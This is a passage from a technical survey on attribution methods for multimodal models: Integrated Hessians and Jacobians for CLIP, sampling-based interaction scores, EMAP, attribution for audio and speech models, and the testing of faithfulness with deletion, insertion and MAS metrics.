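Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, found the same leak in a small transformer that adds integers. Integrated Hessians gave the minus sign an individual effect, even though it should have none until the next number is known. To fix this, they compute an input's attribution with other inputs present and again with them masked, and count the difference as interaction. Applied to IG on $vt^2$, this gives no individual effects and splits the interaction ⅓ to ⅔, as IG does. The method also works with attribution methods other than IG.

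Integrated Hessians also have practical limits. Networks built from ReLU units are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace ReLU with a smooth approximation after training. Computation is a greater obstacle, because a prompt with 576 image tokens and 12 text tokens has 6,912 patch-word pairs, and the second derivatives have to pass back through the entire language model.

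The double integral at least costs less than it seems to. Because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ appear only as a product, one integral can replace it:

$$\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,h(\alpha\beta)\,d\alpha\,d\beta = \int_0^1 (-s\ln s)\,h(s)\,ds$$

With 50 steps, that means 50 points along the path instead of 2,500 combinations.

### Integrated Jacobians for separate encoders

CLIP, a model that rates how well a caption fits a picture, has a much simpler structure. One encoder turns the picture into a vector $g(v)$, another turns the caption into a vector $h(t)$, and the similarity is their dot product:

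$$F(v,t) = \sum_k g_k(v)\,h_k(t)$$

Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, use this structure to divide the interaction among pairs of patches and words. Their baselines are a black image and padding tokens. The derivation has four steps:

1. Start from the four-run difference and write it as a double integral of second derivatives, in which the image and the text move from their baselines independently:

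$$I = \sum_{i,j}\int\!\!\int \frac{\partial^2 F(x,y)}{\partial x_i\,\partial y_j}\,dx_i\,dy_j$$

2. Insert the dot product. Each second derivative becomes $\sum_k \frac{\partial g_k(x)}{\partial x_i}\frac{\partial h_k(y)}{\partial y_j}$. The first factor depends only on the image and the second only on the text, so the double integral splits into a product of two single integrals.

3. Follow a straight line in each integral, as IG does. This gives an average matrix of gradients for each encoder, the integrated Jacobian:

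$$J^{v}_{ki} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial g_k\big(v' + \alpha(v - v')\big)}{\partial v_i}\,d\alpha, \qquad J^{t}_{kj} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial h_k\big(t' + \beta(t - t')\big)}{\partial t_j}\,d\beta$$

4. Multiply the two to get a score for every pair of input numbers, and add these up over the dimensions of each patch and word:

$$A_{ij} = (v_i - v'_i)\,\Big(\sum_k J^{v}_{ki}\,J^{t}_{kj}\Big)\,(t_j - t'_j)$$

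The scores add up to the interaction, apart from numerical integration errors. They add up to the similarity only if the other three outputs are close to zero. The method takes 50 steps for each of the two encoders and no second derivatives, whereas a double integral at the same resolution would take 2,500 combinations. For $F = vt$, the method gives an interaction of 1, without the main effects that Integrated Hessians produce.

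### What the scores reveal about CLIP

Moeller and colleagues tested whether the scores link words to the right objects. For about 3,500 pictures and captions from COCO in which a mentioned object appeared only once, they found the patch with the highest score for that object's name. With OpenAI's CLIP, the patch lay inside the hand-drawn box around the object in 79.0% of cases. With the next best method, a simpler gradient method called Interaction-CAM, it did so in 54.6%. On Flickr30k, the figures were 72.1% and 51.4%.

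The scores matched hand-drawn boxes, which doesn't make them faithful, but they also did better than the alternatives when the researchers removed patches in order of score. The area under the similarity curve (lower is better) was 16.3, compared with 20.3 for the next best method and 20.5 for a random order.

In pictures with two different objects, the score between a word and its own object was positive in 97.1% of cases, and the score between the word and the other object was negative in 65.6%. This suggests that a mismatch often lowers the similarity CLIP computes between an image and a caption. A more direct test by Moeller and colleagues supports this. When they replaced an object's name in 100 COCO captions with that of a plausible but absent object, the similarity fell in 95.2% of cases, and so did the score between the name and the object's box. On a second dataset, the similarity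 fell in 89.1% of cases and the score in only 74.1%.

About half of the clear failures involved objects that usually appear together, such as those in bathrooms or on baseball fields. CLIP may have learned to match the whole scene instead of the object.

The experiments attribute to the second-to-last layer of each encoder, which blurs positions within the picture but can't move image evidence into the text.

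### Multimodal language models

Language models with image input lack this separation. The text positions read from the image positions in successive layers, so the gradient for a word depends on the image, and the second derivative doesn't split into an image factor and a text factor. Step 1 of the derivation still holds if the model is smooth enough, but step 2 fails, so the analyst would need second derivatives at every combination of image strength and text strength.

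If a map over patches is enough, two ordinary IG runs can replace the double integral. Both fade in only the picture. The caption is present throughout the first run and at its baseline throughout the second. Subtracting the second set of scores from the first gives each patch a score for its part in the interaction, and by completeness these add up to

$$\big[F(v,t) - F(v',t)\big] - \big[F(v,t') - F(v',t')\big] = I .$$

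For the tumbleweed post, such a map would leave out anything in the picture that raises the score equally with and without the caption. Replacing one word at a time instead of the whole caption would show which words the patches interact with, but it would take one more run for each word. Completeness guarantees only the sum of the patch scores, so the individual scores still need a faithfulness test.

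### A comparison with human gaze

In *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (August 2026), Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó compared integrated Jacobians with a classic finding about eye movements. In a 1999 experiment, Altmann and Kamide showed people scenes with several objects while a sentence played. People looked at the cake before the sentence mentioned it when they heard "the boy will eat", but looked at various movable objects when they heard "the boy will move".

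Shankar and colleagues computed patch-word scores for the original 18 pictures with four CLIP models. They summed the scores of the words up to each point in the sentence, set negative values to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to 1. Then they subtracted the average score of the other objects from that of the target object. Before the target's name appeared, this difference was 0.267 larger with verbs such as "eat" than with verbs such as "move" (p < 0.001). After the name appeared, the effect of the verb shrank to 0.033 and was no longer significant. This matches the pattern in people, although they did not compare the scores with individual eye movements.

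The result depends on how the scores are processed. Without any normalization, the effect disappeared in all four models. Shifting the scores instead of discarding negative ones preserved it in three models, and a softmax preserved it in two. A fifth model gave the target negative scores as soon as the verb appeared, and the researchers excluded it.

Negative scores didn't help here, which seems to conflict with the finding that they mark mismatches. Both can be true, since people's gaze may not respond to how badly an object fits. But we can't tell from the study whether the scores are faithful. CLIP may have learned that "eat" and "cake" go together, in which case the scores would resemble human gaze for a simpler reason than prediction. Shankar and colleagues note that the original human data has the same ambiguity.

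### Estimating interactions by sampling

Other methods avoid gradients and apply the four-run difference to pairs of tokens. MultiSHAP, from Wang and Wang (2025), in *MultiSHAP*, uses a set $S$ of other tokens that stay visible. For a patch $i$ and a word $j$, it computes

$$\Delta_{ij}(S) = F(S \cup \{i,j\}) - F(S \cup \{i\}) - F(S \cup \{j\}) + F(S)$$

and averages the result over random choices of $S$. The exact version of this average is the Shapley interaction index. Because the method needs only the model's outputs, it works on closed models that return a suitable score, and on models that mix image and text internally.

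The method requires many model runs, and their number grows with the product of the numbers of samples, patches and words. On a laptop, the small model ViLT, with only 49 patches, took 17.5 seconds per example using 32 samples and 70 seconds using 128. A prompt with 576 image tokens and 12 words would need hundreds of thousands of runs of a far larger model.

Wang and Wang summarize each example by its synergy ratio, the sum of the positive interactions divided by the sum of all absolute values. They read a ratio above 0.5 as a sign that the model mainly combines image and text constructively. The averages on four datasets were between 0.515 and 0.558. Random errors with no preferred sign would give a ratio of about 0.5, so these figures are weak evidence of synergy. The maps of individual examples are more informative. For example, when ViLT correctly answered "no" to "Are both dogs white?",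 the white dog had negative interactions with the question and the brown dog had positive ones.

FIxLIP, from Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, fits all the scores at once. It masks tokens at random, records the similarity and finds the single-token scores $e_i$ and pair scores $e_{ij}$ that best reproduce it:

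$$F(S) \approx e_0 + \sum_{i \in S} e_i + \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq S} e_{ij}$$

Each token stays visible with probability $p$. At $p = 0.5$, every combination of tokens has equal weight, which gives a version of the Banzhaf value, an alternative to the Shapley value. A higher $p$ keeps the inputs closer to what the model normally receives.

CLIP's separate encoders help here too, because the analyst can encode 1,000 masked pictures and 1,000 masked captions, then score all million combinations with dot products. A multimodal language model would have to process each combination separately. FIxLIP used about 2.1 million combinations per example, in roughly the time that Shapley interactions took for 131,000 without the dot-product shortcut. But 196 patches and 30 text tokens still form 25,425 pairs, so for larger inputs FIxLIP scores only the most promising ones.

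Baniecki and colleagues also tested integrated Jacobians. They joined up to four photographs into one picture, named the objects in the caption and measured how much of the interaction had the right sign in the right place. With four objects, where a random explanation would score 0.25, the results were:

| Method | Recognition score |
|---|---|
| Shapley values of single tokens | 0.37 |
| FIxLIP, Banzhaf interactions | 0.81–0.85 |
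| FIxLIP, Shapley interactions | 0.86 |
| Integrated Jacobians | 0.92 |

Single-token scores can't show which word belongs to which photograph, so their low result is expected. Integrated Jacobians did worse than FIxLIP in deletion and insertion tests, probably because they leave out the effects of single tokens and the interactions within each modality. Ranking tokens by importance requires those effects as well.

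### Testing a whole dataset with EMAP

A model may be able to combine image and text and still gain nothing from doing so on a particular dataset. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, test this by removing all interactions from a model's predictions and checking whether its accuracy falls. They call the method EMAP. It runs the model on every combination of the $N$ texts and $N$ images in a test set, including mismatched ones, and replaces each original prediction with

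$$\hat F(v_i, t_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} F(v_j, t_i) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} F(v_i, t_j) - \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{j,k} F(v_j, t_k).$$

The first term is the text's average score over all images, the second is the image's average score over all texts, and the third is the overall average. The result is a sum of one function of the image and one function of the text, and no other such sum approximates the scores with a smaller squared error.

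The tumbleweed post shows what this removes. Suppose a model gives a score of 1 to the two mean combinations and 0 to the harmless ones:

| Picture | "look how many people love you" | "look how many people hate you" |
|---|---|---|
| Tumbleweed | 1 | 0 |
| Crowd | 0 | 1 |

Every row and column averages 0.5, so EMAP gives all four posts a score of 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the model's accuracy falls from perfect to chance.

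The difference between a prediction and its EMAP version is the four-run interaction averaged over all the test images and texts as baselines, so an analyst doesn't have to decide what a blank picture or an empty caption looks like. However, 500 examples require 250,000 runs. If the model writes text, the analyst must also use the same target score for every combination, such as "yes" against "no".

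Hessel and Lee applied EMAP to LXMERT, an older model that chooses from a list of answers. They used VQA 2.0 and GQA, two sets of questions about pictures, both designed to require both modalities. Removing the interactions reduced the model's accuracy from 70.3% to 40.5% on VQA 2.0 and from 60.3% to 41.0% on GQA. They then tested the best model they could find for each of seven tasks based on social media posts, such as predicting sentiment or popularity. On six of them, removing the interactions barely reduced performance, even where a model capable of interactions had beaten a simple linear one. On these six tasks, models agreed with their EMAP versions on more than 95% of labels, about as often as two copies trained with different random seeds.

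These results describe particular models from 2020, and a better model might detect interactions they missed. Newer work also finds large differences between datasets. *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) splits the information behind the answers of 20 vision-language models into parts available from only one modality, from either one, or only from both together. The joint part was larger than the part unique to the text on MMBench, MMStar and POPE, but the text alone accounted for more than 60% on MMMU, PMC-VQA and Reefknot.

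Measured interactions can be very small. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) measures interactions between whole modalities with InterSHAP, which expresses them as a share of the model's total behavior. A training objective designed to encourage interactions raised this share from 5.78% to 7.32% on UR-FUNNY, a humor dataset, and from 1.34% to 2.54% on the medical dataset MIMIC. The estimates were too noisy to compare methods on test sets of 686 and 138 examples.

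A low average can hide the posts that matter most to a moderator. On *RuleSafe-VL*, for example, a model could misjudge every case that needs image and text together and lose at most 2.5 percentage points of accuracy. Hessel and Lee suggest also comparing each prediction with its EMAP version to find inputs where the label changes. In a moderation queue, separate scores for the picture and the caption would be most misleading for those posts.

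## Audio and speech inputs

A voice message can mean the opposite of its transcript, as when someone says "great job" in a mocking tone. A moderator may therefore want to know whether a model flagged a message for its words or its tone. Integrated Gradients applies to audio in the same way as to images, but audio adds two difficulties. Silence can itself be evidence, and speech often reaches the model along with a transcript of the same words.

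### Units of sound

An analyst can score sound in pieces as short as one waveform sample or as long as a word. The table's figures for samples and for cells of a spectrogram (a grid of energy by time and frequency) come from a sound classifier tested in *Evaluating the Temporal Detection Capability of Integrated Gradients Applied on Sound Classifier* (Dumpis and Virtanen, 2026). The encoder frame entry comes from *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues, 2026), and the audio token entry from *Dr. SHAP-AV* (Cappellazzo, Petridis and Pantic, 2026).

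| Unit | Length | Number in 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Waveform sample | 0.03 ms | 320,000 |
| Spectrogram cell, 64 frequency bands | 10 ms | 64,000 |
| Encoder frame | 20 ms | 500 |
| Audio token in a language model | 80 ms | 125 |

To score whole words, the analyst needs their start and end times, which a forced aligner finds by matching the transcript to the recording.

The signed IG total for the audio doesn't depend on how the analyst groups the scores, but the individual scores can be unreliable. In *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a speech model on three tasks: identifying the speaker's gender, the speaker, and the intent of a spoken command. They trained nine copies for each task, each with a different random seed, and the nine gave almost identical answers. For each pair of copies, they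 measured how much the top-scoring 20% of units overlapped. Chance would give an overlap of about 20%.

Integrated Gradients was generally the most reliable of four methods, but the overlap was below 50% for most tasks. Averaging the scores within each word didn't help. Removing whole words from the recording and measuring the effect was much more reliable, but only for spoken commands, where the answer depends on particular words.

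Some of this disagreement may be real, since two models can give the same answer for different reasons. Staněk and colleagues applied IG to three deepfake speech detectors with similar error rates. One relied mostly on background noise and silence, another on individual speech sounds, and the third on word boundaries and missing frequencies. However, these detectors had different architectures, so they were more likely to differ than nine copies of one model.

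### Silence as a baseline

The usual baseline for a recording is digital silence, a waveform of zeros. On the straight path from there, IG simply turns up the volume. Many models convert the waveform into the logarithm of the energy $E$ in each spectrogram cell, and at the point $\alpha$ on the path this becomes

$$\log(\alpha^2 E) = \log E + 2\log\alpha .$$

Scaling the waveform changes every cell of its log spectrogram by the same amount, so the sound's pattern stays intact until the energy reaches the lowest value the model registers. With 50 evenly spaced steps, the first step is only 34 decibels quieter than the full recording. If the model already recognizes the sound at that volume, most of the change in its output happens before the first step, and the completeness check should reveal the error. Interpolating the spectrogram instead gives a different path and possibly different scores.

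Digital silence may not be neutral either. One of the detectors, AASIST, often treated unusually clean silence as a sign of a deepfake. To test this, Staněk and colleagues moved the vectors for non-speech frames most of the way toward the average silence in genuine recordings. At the original threshold, the share of deepfakes that AASIST accepted as genuine rose from 4.06% to 99.99%. For the other two detectors, the share rose from 3.98% to 47.01% and from 5.26% to 5.50%.

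With a new threshold, AASIST could still separate deepfakes from genuine speech with an error rate of 5.08%. The change had mainly moved all the scores toward "genuine". A baseline that moves every score this much would also change the totals.

Staněk and colleagues therefore used the average vector of genuine speech as their baseline. They rejected a vector of zeros as unlike anything the encoder normally produces, and noise as a meaningless reference for speech. With this baseline, the scores reflect how a recording differs from typical genuine speech, which suits a deepfake detector. An average of ordinary speech would similarly be a good baseline for questions about the voice message's tone, but not for measuring everything the recording contributes.

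Methods that remove short pieces of sound must also choose what to put in their place. *Listening with Attention* (2026) points out that naive masking can break the continuity of speech. AASIST's scores often peaked at sharp cuts to silence, so replacing a piece with zeros could add evidence as well as remove it. Two alternatives to zeros are white noise and an average of the neighboring segments.

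### From a token to a sound clip

A listener can check an audio score by playing the sound it refers to. If the encoder makes one frame per $h$ samples, the model merges $d$ frames into each token, and the recording has $r$ samples per second, then token $i$ (counting from 0) starts at

$$t_i = \frac{i\,h\,d}{r}\ \text{seconds}.$$

With $h = 320$, $d = 4$ and $r = 16{,}000$, each token covers 0.08 seconds and token 40 starts at 3.2 seconds. A clip this short is hard to judge by ear, so it makes sense to play some of the surrounding sound too. Staněk and colleagues averaged the scores over about 120 milliseconds and showed annotators the curve with the recording and its spectrogram. Three researchers spent about 40 hours in total labeling the strongest cues in 100 recordings.

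The formula gives a token's position, but the evidence in the token may come from elsewhere in the recording. In Qwen3-Omni, for example, the audio encoder mixes information within 8-second blocks (Ying, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*). Encoders can also shift evidence in time. Zeyer, Schlüter and Ney used gradients to locate words in recordings (2026, *Gradient-Based Speech-to-Text Alignment for Any ASR Model*). In one model for live transcription, the word boundaries were on average 80 milliseconds early when they took the gradient at the spectrogram and 274 milliseconds late at the encoder's output. In Whisper, a widely used speech recognizer, the shift was about 10 milliseconds at either point.

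Dumpis and Virtanen tested how well IG locates sounds in time. They trained a classifier to detect which of ten household sounds occurred in a 10-second clip, using labels without timings. They then applied IG with a silent baseline and averaged the absolute scores over 100-millisecond frames. The highest score fell within the right sound in 82.6% of cases, compared with 28.3% for random scores and 15.9% for scores based on loudness. The overlap between high-scoring frames and the sound (the intersection divided by the union) was 0.39, compared with 0.19 for random scores. Overlap was highest for continuous sounds such as an electric shaver (0.67) and lowest for the clatter of dishes (0.20).

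An audio language model can locate the relevant sound and still answer incorrectly. *TRACE* (Morais, Kim and colleagues, 2026) computed Shapley values for short windows of synthetic scenes and divided each sound's share of the attribution by its share of the clip. For example, a bark that lasts one second out of ten and gets 30% of the attribution has a ratio of 3. In most of the errors made by five audio language models, the relevant sound had a ratio above 1.

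### When speech and transcript carry the same words

Let $a$ be the strength of the evidence in the audio and $t$ that in the transcript, and suppose either one is enough:

$$F(a, t) = \max(a, t)$$

The baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1). Removing either modality alone leaves the score at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. The modality added first raises the score by 1 and the second adds 0, so averaging over both orders gives each a Shapley value of ½.

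IG is undefined here because the two strengths are equal all along the straight path, and the maximum has no gradient where they are equal. Software still returns a number, but it depends on how the programmer wrote the function. For example, $t + \mathrm{ReLU}(a - t)$ and $a + \mathrm{ReLU}(t - a)$ both equal the maximum. If the software sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0, the first version assigns all the attribution to the transcript and the second assigns it all to the audio.

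A smooth version of the maximum solves this problem:

$$F_k(a,t) = \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{e^{ka} + e^{kt}}{2}, \qquad \frac{\partial F_k}{\partial a} = \frac{e^{ka}}{e^{ka} + e^{kt}}$$

A larger $k$ makes the function closer to the exact maximum. When $a = t$, both gradients are ½, so IG gives ½ to each modality. But this split is sensitive to small differences between $a$ and $t$. The table shows the scores when the audio is 10% stronger than the transcript, with the audio score first in each cell.

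| Method | $a = 1$, $t = 1$ | $a = 1.1$, $t = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one at a time | 0 and 0 | 0.1 and 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.6 and 0.5 |
| IG, exact maximum | undefined | 1.1 and 0 |
| IG, smooth, $k = 10$ | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.68 and 0.38 |
| IG, smooth, $k = 100$ | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.02 and 0.07 |

A small difference in strength can give one modality nearly all the IG credit, even though the other could replace it almost completely. Reporting the effect of each modality alone (1 and 1) and their interaction (−1) is more informative.

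A transcript captures only part of the useful information in a recording. In *GlobeAudio* (2026), Qwen3-Omni-Flash correctly answered 72.1% of questions about recordings when given the audio, 63.4% when given a transcript instead, and 47.2% when given neither. The transcript therefore provided about two thirds of the accuracy gain from the audio.

A model can also make little use of one of the two sources. *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* (2026) tested two versions of a model that rates translations using both the speech and its transcript. Swapping in the wrong audio lowered the rank correlation with human ratings by only 1.4 and 0.3 percentage points, while swapping in the wrong transcript lowered it by 17.2 and 30.6. A wrong transcript adds misleading evidence as well as removing the right evidence, so this test doesn't measure how well the model would do with no transcript.

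Training can change how much each modality contributes, even when the recordings stay the same. Ying and colleagues used Qwen3-Omni to predict the brain activity of people watching a television series from its video, audio and transcript. They computed exact Shapley values for the three modalities, replacing each absent one with an average embedding. Fine-tuning the model on brain data raised the audio's contribution by 39% and lowered the transcript's by 17%. A version without audio reached a correlation of 0.303 with the measured activity, compared with 0.326 for the full model, so the other two modalities could replace much of what the audio provided.

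### IG in speech scoring

*Speaker-Conditioned Hierarchical Modeling for Automated Speech Scoring* (Singla, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) is an early example of using IG to compare audio with text. The researchers trained models to grade the spoken English of 7,198 people, who each answered six questions. One encoder processed the recording and another processed an automatic transcript.

The baseline was all zeros because the grading rules give an empty answer a score of zero. The model might not score a vector of zeros as zero, so an analyst should check that it does. IG attributed more to the text than to the audio on all six questions. The audio's relative contribution was highest on questions 3 and 4, which were among the harder ones. Singla and colleagues suggest that delivery matters more when the question is difficult.

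The split between text and audio is easier to trust in this model than in a language model, because this model combines them only in a final linear layer. The grade is therefore the sum of a text part and an audio part. Since the two parts don't interact, the choice of integration path can't change either modality's total.

Audio can contribute to the grade without improving accuracy. Adding audio to this type of model slightly lowered its average agreement with human graders, from 0.520 to 0.514 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On question 4, where the audio's relative contribution was among the highest, agreement fell from 0.577 to 0.573.

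### Music questions

In *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music*, Morais and Fuentes (2025) applied MM-SHAP, the Shapley measure based on absolute values, to two audio language models that answered multiple-choice questions about music clips. The researchers divided the waveform into as many pieces as there were text tokens, then replaced text tokens with a mask token and pieces of the waveform with zeros.

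| Model | Prompt | Accuracy | Audio share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | With a worked example | 44% | 23% |
| Qwen-Audio | Without | 47% | 21% |
| MU-LLaMA | With a worked example | 30% | 50% |
| MU-LLaMA | Without | 32% | 47% |

The more accurate model relied less on the audio. Random scores would also give an audio share of 50%, because there are equal numbers of audio and text pieces and absolute values don't cancel, so MU-LLaMA's share may not show the balanced use of the two modalities that Morais and Fuentes describe. MU-LLaMA's accuracy was not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and its high audio scores were scattered across the clips.

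Qwen-Audio sometimes used the relevant part of a clip despite its low audio share. When it answered that a clip contained a bell, the positive audio scores for the word "bell" were concentrated where the bell rang. The same held for other questions about a single sound. Its audio share rose to 73% when the researchers asked it to describe the clips rather than answer questions about them.

### Speech and lip movements

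Cappellazzo and colleagues studied six models that transcribe speech from sound and video of the speaker's lips. Three of them use a Llama language model. The researchers masked tokens by setting them to zero and estimated Shapley values from 2,000 sampled combinations. Whisper-Flamingo's encoder produces twice as many audio vectors as video vectors per second. For this model, each mask covered 0.04 seconds of either modality, so the extra vectors didn't inflate audio's measured contribution.

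The table shows the audio share (in %) on recordings from BBC programs. At 0 decibels the speech and the added noise have equal power, and at −10 decibels the noise has ten times the power of the speech.

| Model | Clean | 0 dB | −10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-AVSR | 65.4 | 62.2 | 46.0 |
| Omni-AVSR | 59.9 | 57.3 | 42.7 |
| Auto-AVSR | 56.5 | 56.3 | 55.3 |
| Whisper-Flamingo | 94.7 | 93.1 | 88.3 |

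Most models relied more on the video as the noise increased. On TED talks, Whisper-Flamingo's audio share fell much further, to about 40% at −10 decibels. Cappellazzo and colleagues attribute the difference to its video encoder, which had been fine-tuned on the TED talks.

They interpret the remaining audio share under heavy noise as a bias toward audio. That may be right, but noisy audio can also get large absolute scores by pushing the output in the wrong direction. Using absolute values could also have inflated the video's share on clean recordings. Removing the video from these recordings barely changed the error rate, while removing the audio increased it at least tenfold in most models, yet the video still got about a third of the attribution in several of them. Some of that share is legitimate, because Shapley values include what the video adds when much of the audio is missing.

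### Speech translation with a written transcript

Some speech translation models transcribe a recording and then translate it, with the recording still available. In *Listening or Reading?*, Romero-Díaz, Gállego and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a model still uses the recording while translating. They used Value Zeroing, which zeroes the information a token passes to other positions and measures how much those positions change.

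Speech tokens contributed only 2.3% while the standard model generated its translation. Their share was 3.5% in a version also trained to translate directly from speech, and 5.1% in a version whose training included corrupted transcripts.

Behavioral tests supported the low speech share measured for the standard model. When the researchers replaced part of the transcript with fluent but unrelated words, the model's translations got worse almost as quickly as they did without the recording. The version trained on corrupted transcripts held up much better, even with 30% of the words replaced, although its speech share was less than three percentage points higher. It was also the best at translating sentences whose meaning depends on emphasis, but it got both members of a pair right only 17.7% of the time, compared with 16.6% for the standard model.

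The 2.3% also understates how much the translation depends on the recording, because the model wrote the transcript from the speech. As with the written description of the tumbleweed, the intermediate text is credited with information that came from the original input.

### Gradients on audio language models

Few studies apply IG directly to audio language models, but some use related gradient methods. *Self-Improvement for Audio Large Language Model using Unlabeled Speech* (2025) multiplies attention weights by their gradients to compare the audio with earlier text tokens. Zeyer and colleagues tested three speech language models on spontaneous conversation. They took the gradient of each token's log-probability with respect to the audio and searched for the best word boundaries. The table gives the average error in milliseconds.

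| Model | Gradient | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Voxtral | 74 | 52 |
| Phi-4-MM | 104 | 79 |
| Canary-Qwen | 99 | 211 |

The attention method had an advantage because it could use labeled recordings to choose its attention heads. Gradients were also active during silence, and in one comparison, giving louder frames more weight reduced Voxtral's error from 94 to 75 milliseconds. IG found word boundaries no better than a single gradient did, but the test didn't measure each modality's total contribution.

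Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026) come closer to comparing modalities in *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*. They paired recordings with text that contradicted the voice, such as a claim that a female speaker was male, and gave both to Qwen2-Audio-7B. Their method, attribution patching, multiplies the difference in an internal activation between two runs by the gradient at one of them, which amounts to IG with a single step. The text's contribution was 3.29 and the audio's 0.18, a ratio of about 18 to 1.

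The audio vectors that entered the language model still contained the information in the voice, since a simple classifier could identify the speaker's gender from them with 100% accuracy. In open-ended answers, the model followed the false text every time, but only 38% of the time when Banerjee and colleagues stopped the generated words from attending to the claim in the middle layers. This confirms that the text had a strong influence, but it doesn't confirm the ratio of 18 to 1. A single gradient can miss saturated effects, and scores computed inside the model may attribute evidence from the audio to text positions.

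## Testing whether cross-modal attributions are faithful

An attribution for a picture and a caption has to correctly identify which tokens matter within each modality and how much each modality contributes. A method can do the first without the second. For example, if it makes every image score ten times too small, the patches keep their order, so a test that ranks only patches can't detect the error.

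In the following example, two patches add 4 and 1 to the target score, and two words add 3 and 2. The table compares the correct attribution scores with two wrong versions. The insertion columns give the area under the recovery curve when we restore one token at a time. The last column uses MAS, a version of the test that also checks the size of the attribution scores.

| Scores | Patches | Words | Image share | Insertion, patches only | Insertion, joint | MAS insertion, joint |
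|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4, 1 | 3, 2 | 50% | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Image scores divided by 10 | 0.4, 0.1 | 3, 2 | 9% | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Top patch multiplied by 10 | 40, 1 | 3, 2 | 89% | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.45 |

The patches-only test gives all three the same result. Only MAS detects both errors. The joint test detects the first but misses the second, because 40, 3, 2, 1 is still the correct order.

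### Ranking patches alone or with the words

Yuan and colleagues' experiments show the same difference. Removing the calibration step from their method, VTRACE, made its joint scores slightly worse but left its image-only scores unchanged (0.631 for insertion and 0.327 for deletion).

The order of other methods changed between the two tests. On the MMStar benchmark, ReAGent, which swaps tokens for plausible alternatives, scored slightly higher than the gradient-based method HETA on image-only insertion (0.505 against 0.497) but lower in the joint test (0.371 against 0.489). We can't tell from these scores whether ReAGent ranked the words badly or got the balance between modalities wrong. A third test on the words alone would help, since good results on each modality separately and a bad joint result would suggest that the balance was wrong.

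Many studies don't test modalities jointly. Shen removed only image patches, and *Multi-Modal Interpretability for Enhanced Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports separate tests for images and text.

An analyst who applies these tests to IG should also check how the code sorts the tokens. Yuan and colleagues sort by absolute score, which is harmless for VTRACE because its scores are never negative. IG scores can be negative, so sorting them this way would put the strongest evidence against the answer near the top of the list. Removing that evidence raises the output, but the curves Yuan and colleagues use can only fall during deletion, so the rise wouldn't show.

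### Unnatural inputs and broken questions

The output in a deletion test may drop because the altered input is unfamiliar. Many implementations therefore replace tokens instead of deleting them, as *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes. In multimodal tests, each modality needs its own substitute, such as the blur and padding that Yuan and colleagues use.

These substitutes may not be equally severe. A blurred photograph still shows colors and layout, while padding removes a word completely and may also confuse the model. The joint test would then favor methods that rank words highly, whether or not the words were better evidence. Repeating the test with a stronger blur and a different text substitute would show how much the ranking of methods depends on the substitutes.

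Liang and colleagues focus on removing small parts of the image because, once a large part is missing, unnatural inputs and saturation can dominate the result.

Removing text can also destroy the question. Suppose a model answers "two" when asked "How many dogs are in the picture?" Deleting "how many" makes "two" a much less likely answer, even though those words contain no information about the number of dogs. A joint deletion test therefore rewards a method for ranking "how many" highest.

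Yuan and colleagues protect the chat template from removal but not the question. VTRACE's average deletion score fell from 0.327 with patches alone to 0.187 in the joint test, as we would expect if removing a few question words is enough to make the response unlikely. For the tumbleweed post, the analyst should keep the instruction in place, as in the baseline. Using the contrast between "yes" and "no" as the target score would also help, because a question with missing words lowers the probability of both answers.

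### Scores that take magnitude into account

*Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment* (Walker, Simon and colleagues, 2024) shows that adding the same constant to every score changes the proportions between the scores but not the result of an ordinary deletion or insertion test. The paper then introduces Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS).

Let $r_k$ be the fraction of the model's response that has returned after $k$ insertion steps, and $m_k$ the fraction of the total absolute score that belongs to the restored tokens. MAS subtracts the gap between the two from the insertion curve:

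$$\mathrm{MAS}_{\text{ins}} = \text{area under } \big(r_k - |r_k - m_k|\big)$$

For deletion, where lower is better, it adds the gap instead, and the two fractions are the shares of the response and the attribution that remain. In the second row of the table, restoring the two words brings back 50% of the response, but the words hold 91% of the attribution, so the penalty at that step is 0.41.

Walker and colleagues compare, for example, two attribution maps for a photograph of a warplane. On ordinary insertion, a variant of IG scored 0.992 and guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients, scored 0.975. The IG map had more background noise, so its penalty was larger, at 0.183 against 0.067. After subtracting the penalties, guided backpropagation scored higher, at 0.908 against 0.809.

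One drawback of MAS for comparing modalities with IG is that it uses absolute scores, while IG's completeness property concerns signed ones. In the earlier example with 576 image tokens, the image had 30% of the signed total but 76% of the absolute total. If the effects add up, restoring the whole image brings back 30% of the response, and MAS penalizes the correct scores because this doesn't match the 76% absolute share. Using signed sums for $m_k$ avoids this, provided the total isn't close to zero.

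Interactions cause the other problem. With the target score $2vt$, IG assigns half of the attribution to the picture, but restoring the picture alone recovers none of the score. Any pair of attributions for the picture and caption would be penalized in at least one order of insertion, so a low MAS can result from an interaction rather than a mistake in the attributions.

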